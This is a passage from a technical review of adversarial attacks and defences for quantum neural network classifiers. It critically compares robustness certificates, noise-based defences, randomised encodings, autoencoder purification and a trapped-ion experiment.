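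Penalising large weights makes a QNN less expressive, because the weights also determine the frequencies in its Fourier series, and small weights let the output change only slowly with the input. If two inputs 0.1 apart belong to opposite classes and should produce outputs of +0.5 and −0.5, then Λ, the bound on that rate of change, must be at least 10. If the penalty reduces Λ to 2, the outputs can differ by at most 0.2, so at least one of the two answers will be weak or wrong.

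Wendlinger and colleagues found that a weight penalty made their re-uploading QNN more robust, but Lipschitz bounds rarely give useful certificates. Without the penalty, their QNN reached a bound of Λ = 106 after long training. At that value, a two-class output of 0.5 would be certified only against changes shorter than 0.005, while changing 256 pixels by 0.1 each produces a change of length 1.6.

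*An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* recommends adversarial training and regularisation, including against crosstalk. A weight penalty may help less against crosstalk than the paper suggests, because crosstalk shifts a gate's angle directly, after the weight has multiplied the data. Shifting k rotations by Δ each can move a Z output by up to kΔ, however small the weights are.

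### Certificates from measured outputs

Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, derive a certificate by treating the classifier as a test for distinguishing the original state σ from the altered state ρ. Let $\beta^*_\alpha(\sigma,\rho)$ be the lowest possible probability of wrongly calling ρ original when the probability of wrongly calling σ altered is at most α.

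Suppose the classifier gives σ the label A with probability $p_A$. If any other label counts as "altered", the first mistake has probability $1-p_A$. The second has the same probability as label A on the altered state. No test can do better than β*, so label A keeps a probability of at least $\beta^*_{1-p_A}$ on ρ. With two classes, the answer stays the same if

$$\beta^*_{1-p_A}(\sigma,\rho) > \tfrac12.$$

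With more classes, let $p_B$ be an upper limit on the second-largest probability. The condition then becomes $\beta^*_{1-p_A}+\beta^*_{p_B}>1$. For two classes it reduces to a limit on the fidelity:

$$F(\rho,\sigma) > \tfrac12+\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}.$$

An output of 0.5 means $p_A$ = 0.75, so the fidelity must exceed 0.933. For states known exactly, that allows a trace distance of up to 0.259, compared with 0.25 from Theorem 1. The gap widens with confidence, and at $p_A$ = 0.95 the limits are 0.53 from fidelity and 0.45 from Theorem 1. An attacker who can apply any gate can flip an output of 0.5 with a change of 0.259, so no certificate against that attacker can guarantee a larger distance.

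The user needs only label counts to compute a robustness certificate. If 750 of 1,000 shots give label A, the estimate of $p_A$, the probability of that label, is 0.75. Weber and colleagues subtract $\sqrt{\ln(1000)/2000}$, or 0.059, to get a lower bound of 0.691 with 99.9% confidence. This bound certifies the prediction against changes to the input state within a trace distance of 0.195. Their procedure gives no certificate if the bound is 0.5 or less, so a ten-class model gets none for an input whose leading label has a probability of 40%.

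The same calculation works when the user has only the altered input. If its certified radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the original would have received the same label. The user has to know the attacker's limit independently, because an input already pushed across the decision boundary can have a large certified radius around the wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of certificate on their 20-qubit superconducting processor. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* gives the certified limit on 1 − F as

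$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two labels. For two classes, this is the same condition as Weber and colleagues' limit on fidelity.

Across ten inputs for each of two tasks, the smallest successful attack found exceeded the certified limit by about 0.003 on average. This gap is small in absolute terms, but for pure states, an infidelity (1 − F) of 0.003 corresponds to a trace distance of about 0.055. Whether the certificate is close to the true limit depends on the size of the gap relative to the certified radius.

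Adversarial training raised the average certified limit of the weakest fifth of inputs by a factor of 4.22 on handwritten letters and 4.74 on quantum data. Measured in trace distance, the limit roughly doubled. Selecting the weakest inputs may also exaggerate the gains, because inputs that score worst on one model tend to score better on another, even if the second model is no more robust overall. A control model retrained on clean data would show how much of the gain comes from the adversarial examples.

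### Verifying a model exactly

A defender who knows the full model can calculate the exact distance from an input state to the nearest state that changes the answer. Quantum circuits act linearly on density matrices, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The tool VeriQR does this calculation and also returns the altered state, which the defender can add to the training data.

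Verification becomes much harder as the number of qubits grows. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* gives the number of steps for each input and each wrong label as order $N^{6.5}$, where $N=2^n$ for n qubits, so each extra qubit multiplies the steps by about 90. Ignoring constant factors, a computer performing $10^{15}$ steps a second would need about 5 seconds for 8 qubits, 10 hours for 10 qubits and nearly 10 years for 12.

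VeriQR saves time by first calculating the certificate from the output probabilities, then running the exact check only on inputs that fail it. But calculating those probabilities in a noisy simulation takes work of order $N^5$, where $N$ doubles with each qubit, so each extra qubit multiplies the work by 32. Storing a single density matrix for 20 qubits takes about 18 terabytes. The 20-qubit experiment could avoid the simulation because the quantum processor supplied the probabilities.

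An exact radius for quantum states can also understate a model's robustness to an attacker who changes only pixels, because the nearest state that changes the answer may be a noisy mixture that no image can produce. Restricting the search to pure states, which are unmixed, removes the convenient mathematical structure. The resulting type of problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

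### Does noise protect a model?

Du, Hsieh and colleagues argued in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (2021) that depolarising noise can provide a certificate. Weber and colleagues restate their result for one qubit. Suppose noise replaces the state with a completely random one with probability q:

$$\sigma \mapsto (1-q)\,\sigma + q\,\tfrac{I}{2}.$$

Each label now has a probability of at least q/2 for any input. An altered input at trace distance T can raise a label's probability by at most (1 − q)T, and therefore multiply it by at most 1 + 2(1 − q)T/q. This bound has the form of differential privacy, with two input states in place of two datasets.

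In the worst case, the leading label's probability falls by this factor and the other label's rises by it. The leading label stays ahead if

$$T < \frac{q}{2(1-q)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}}-1\right).$$

More noise gives a larger radius if $p_A$ stays fixed, but adding noise to a given model also lowers $p_A$. An output of y becomes (1 − q)y, so $p_A$ becomes (1 + (1 − q)y)/2. The table shows the effect of increasing noise when the noiseless output is 0.5.

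| Noise q | Leading label's probability | Radius from the privacy argument | Radius from the output, corrected for q | Shots needed for the same relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 × |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 1.2 × |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.145 | 0.25 | 4 × |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.231 | 0.25 | 100 × |

The privacy radius grows but never reaches the radius available without noise. Weber and colleagues' sharper formula for noisy inputs gives 0.259 at q = 0.5, the same as without noise.

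The certificate is valid, but it doesn't show that noise made the model harder to fool, since depolarising noise never changes an output's sign.

Random noise on the classical features works differently, because it averages the model's output over nearby inputs. If the output is cos(ωx) and the user adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to x, the average output is

$$e^{-\omega^2s^2/2}\cos(\omega x).$$

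With s = 0.3, a component with ω = 1 keeps 96% of its strength and one with ω = 10 keeps about 1%. This removes rapid variations that an attacker could exploit, but also any fine detail the model needs.

Randomised smoothing uses such averaging to certify that small changes to an input will not alter the predicted label. If copies of the input with added noise of standard deviation $s$ get the leading label with probability $p_A$, the certificate covers changes of Euclidean length up to $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, which is 1.64 for $p_A$ = 0.95. *QShield* used $s$ = 0.01, which could certify changes of length 0.04 at most, while its attacks on colour photographs could make changes of length up to 0.43.

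*Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* adds noise to the input features only during training. The noise randomly moves each feature up or down by about 0.02, and the loss includes the model's errors on these altered inputs. The paper reports that the noise adds less than 2% to training time and that leaving it out lowers accuracy under attack by 12 to 14%. The benefit is uncertain because of the weaknesses in the paper's PGD test, described earlier.

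Random changes also prepare a model poorly for deliberately chosen ones. If the output is equally sensitive to each of d features, FGSM shifts it about $\sqrt d$ times as far as random changes of the same size typically do. The factor is 4 for 16 features and 28 for 784.

### Hiding the gradient with random encodings

Randomised encodings are meant to stop an attacker from finding a useful direction in which to perturb the state. In one simple version, the owner applies a secret random unitary R to the encoded state and later reverses it. If an attacker applies a gate W in between, the effect on the original state is $R^\dagger WR$, which the attacker can't predict without knowing R. For many qubits, the average effect over all possible R is close to uniform noise, which can weaken an output but can't steer it towards a chosen label.

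This version doesn't help against altered pixels. They enter before R, so reversing R gives the classifier exactly the altered input the attacker intended.

Other designs leave some randomness in the final output, so that the same input gives different results each time. Gong and colleagues proposed randomised encodings for QNNs in 2024, and *Differentiable Architecture Search* describes their method as hiding gradients, often at the cost of accuracy on clean data. An attacker who can draw the random encodings too can average over them:

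$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_R[f_R(x)] = \mathbb E_R[\nabla_x f_R(x)].$$

An attacker can average gradients over many random runs of the circuit, a method called expectation over transformation. Averaging 100 gradients reduces their random error tenfold. The owner can't easily prevent this, because users also need correct answers despite the randomness. The circuit can classify inputs only if its average output depends on them, and that dependence gives the attacker a gradient to follow.

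*QShield* contains an example of the second case. Its hybrid network scaled the image features to a fixed length and then rotated them in a new random direction on every run, so the quantum circuit received no information about the image.

Averaging gradients over ten runs raised PGD's success rate against this hybrid by at most 2.6 percentage points, so randomness had offered little protection from gradient attacks. It hindered Square Attack more, which compares the model's outputs on successive queries and succeeded far more often when the researchers fixed the random rotation. Images altered to fool these fixed versions also fooled the randomised models, lowering their worst-case accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points.

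One version of the hybrid lost most of its lead over the classical network under stronger attacks. Under a ten-step attack on digits, the hybrid kept 25.3% accuracy and the classical network 11.8%, a lead of 13.5 points. Under the worst of the 30 attacks, they kept 4.3% and 3.0%, a lead of 1.3 points. Testing with only ten steps would therefore have overstated the hybrid's advantage.

Approximate encoding can have a similar blurring effect. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) reports that preparing images approximately made a QNN more resistant to attacks generated on classical models. The paper compares this to random noise obscuring changes that an attacker had tuned to the exact input. The defence still needs to be tested against an attacker who knows the preparation method and could include it when calculating the attack.

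### Cleaning and rejecting inputs

Andrews and colleagues try to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Their quantum autoencoder compresses an image stored in ten qubits into fewer qubits, discards the rest, adds fresh qubits in state 0 and runs the compression backwards. They train it only on clean images, so features unlike those in clean images should end up in the discarded qubits. The quantum autoencoder has 120 trainable parameters, while the classical autoencoder they compare it with has 91,424.

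A second step scores each image by adding half the gap between the classifier's two largest outputs to a measure of how well the image compressed, and rejects the image if the score is too low. The table gives simulated results, in percent, for FGSM attacks on a 100-layer classifier of ten handwritten digits. The last column is calculated from Andrews and colleagues' counts of accepted and rejected images.

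| Budget ε | No defence | Autoencoder only | Reported accuracy with rejection | Images accepted and classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 44.9 | 55.4 | 30.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 66.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.30 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 78.1 | 6.2 |

The autoencoder clearly helps against these attacks, but the reported accuracy with rejection is misleading because a rejected image counts as a success whenever the classifier would have mislabelled it. At an attack budget of ε = 0.30, rejecting every image would score 78.2%, slightly better than the defence. Only about half of the images the defence accepted at that budget were labelled correctly.

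The quantum autoencoder did not always outperform the classical one. On clothing images at ε = 0.10, the 100-layer classifier reached 43.8% accuracy with the quantum autoencoder and 53.0% with the classical one. To make the comparison fair, Andrews and colleagues trained the classical autoencoder only on clean images, though its designers had trained it on adversarial examples.

The attacks appear to target the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could calculate gradients through both circuits and try to keep the rejection score high. Running the defence on hardware would also require extra shots, because it measures the cleaned image before classifying it. Estimating a pixel with a measurement probability of 0.001 to within about 10% takes 100,000 shots.

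### The trapped-ion experiment

*Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* tests a change of architecture on a real device. It starts from a one-qubit re-uploading classifier for handwritten 0s and 1s, with nine trainable parameters. Ordinary software first compressed each image to two numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.

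The new classifier works on the pixels directly. In the design the paper illustrates, it takes 3-by-3 patches from a 28-by-28 image and uploads each to its own qubit in a 7-by-7 grid. Each rotation angle is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels, with the same weights for every patch. Measuring the grid produces a smaller image, which goes through a second, 3-by-3 layer of qubits. Two of the nine final outputs decide the class. The two-class version has 90 trainable parameters.

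The qubits never interact, so a single barium ion can run their circuits one after another. The lack of interaction also makes the model easy to simulate on an ordinary computer, which an attacker could do.

The attack used the genetic algorithm described earlier, but this time it also gave higher scores to images that stayed closer to the original. Each search ran for up to 500 rounds with a population of 200. In the paper's example, pixels changed by an average of 12.6%.

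| Classifier and task | Where it ran | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed images, 0 or 1 | Ideal simulator | 99.6 | 45.1 |
| Compressed images, 0 or 1 | Noisy simulator | 99.5 | 45.2 |
| Patches, 0 or 1 | Ideal simulator | 98.3 | 90.0 |
| Patches, 0 or 1 | Trapped-ion device | 92.0 | 88.0 |
| Patches, three digits | Noisy simulator | 93.5 | 78.1 |

Only the 92% and 88% figures come from the quantum device. Each test used 100 images, so the four-image drop could easily be chance. The improvement over compressed images is much larger, but it isn't clear whether the team reran the search against the new classifier or reused images made to fool the old one. If they reused them, the 88% measures how poorly the old attack transferred to the new classifier.

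This attack may also be poorly suited to the patch design. The 49 patches cover at most 441 of the 784 pixels. Changes to the other pixels have no effect, and a random search can learn to avoid them only by trial and error. The team's reason for not using gradient attacks also looks doubtful. The weighted sums, rotations and probabilities the paper describes are all smooth, so an attacker with access to the model should be able to use PGD, a gradient attack that would be a much harder test.

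The team also calculated Weber and colleagues' certificate from the device's outputs for the 100 clean images. The certificate covered 88 images, five of which the device had mislabelled. The device had also mislabelled three of the 12 uncertified images. Certified answers were right more often, but the certificate guarantees only that a small change won't alter the answer, even if it is wrong. The team also applied the noise-based certificate and found that bit and phase errors made the results differ from the theory for purely depolarising noise.

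### What each defence assumes and proves

| Defence | Main assumption | What it proves | Run on quantum hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Later attacks resemble those used in training | Nothing about unseen attacks | Yes, on 10 and 20 superconducting qubits |
| Lipschitz regularisation | Training can adjust the weights on the data | A limit on how fast the output changes, often a loose one | Tested in simulation |
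| Depolarising noise | The noise is uniform and its strength is known | A radius no larger than the noiseless model already had | Yes, a certificate calculated from trapped-ion outputs |
| Hypothesis-testing certificate | The attacker can move the state only a limited distance | The same answer for every state within the radius | Yes, on a trapped ion; an equivalent formula on 20 superconducting qubits |
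| Exact verification | The defender knows the full model, and it is small | The exact radius for quantum states | No, VeriQR uses classical simulation |
| Randomised encoding | The attacker can't learn the randomness or average over it | Small gradients, for some random encodings | Tested in simulation |
| Random noise on features | Attacks stay small compared with the noise | A radius if the user applies randomised smoothing, otherwise nothing | Tested under attack only in simulation |
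| Quantum autoencoder | Altered inputs compress worse than clean ones | Nothing | Tested in simulation |
| Patch-based classifier | The attacker searches without gradients | Nothing by itself | Yes, on one trapped ion with 100 clean and 100 altered images |
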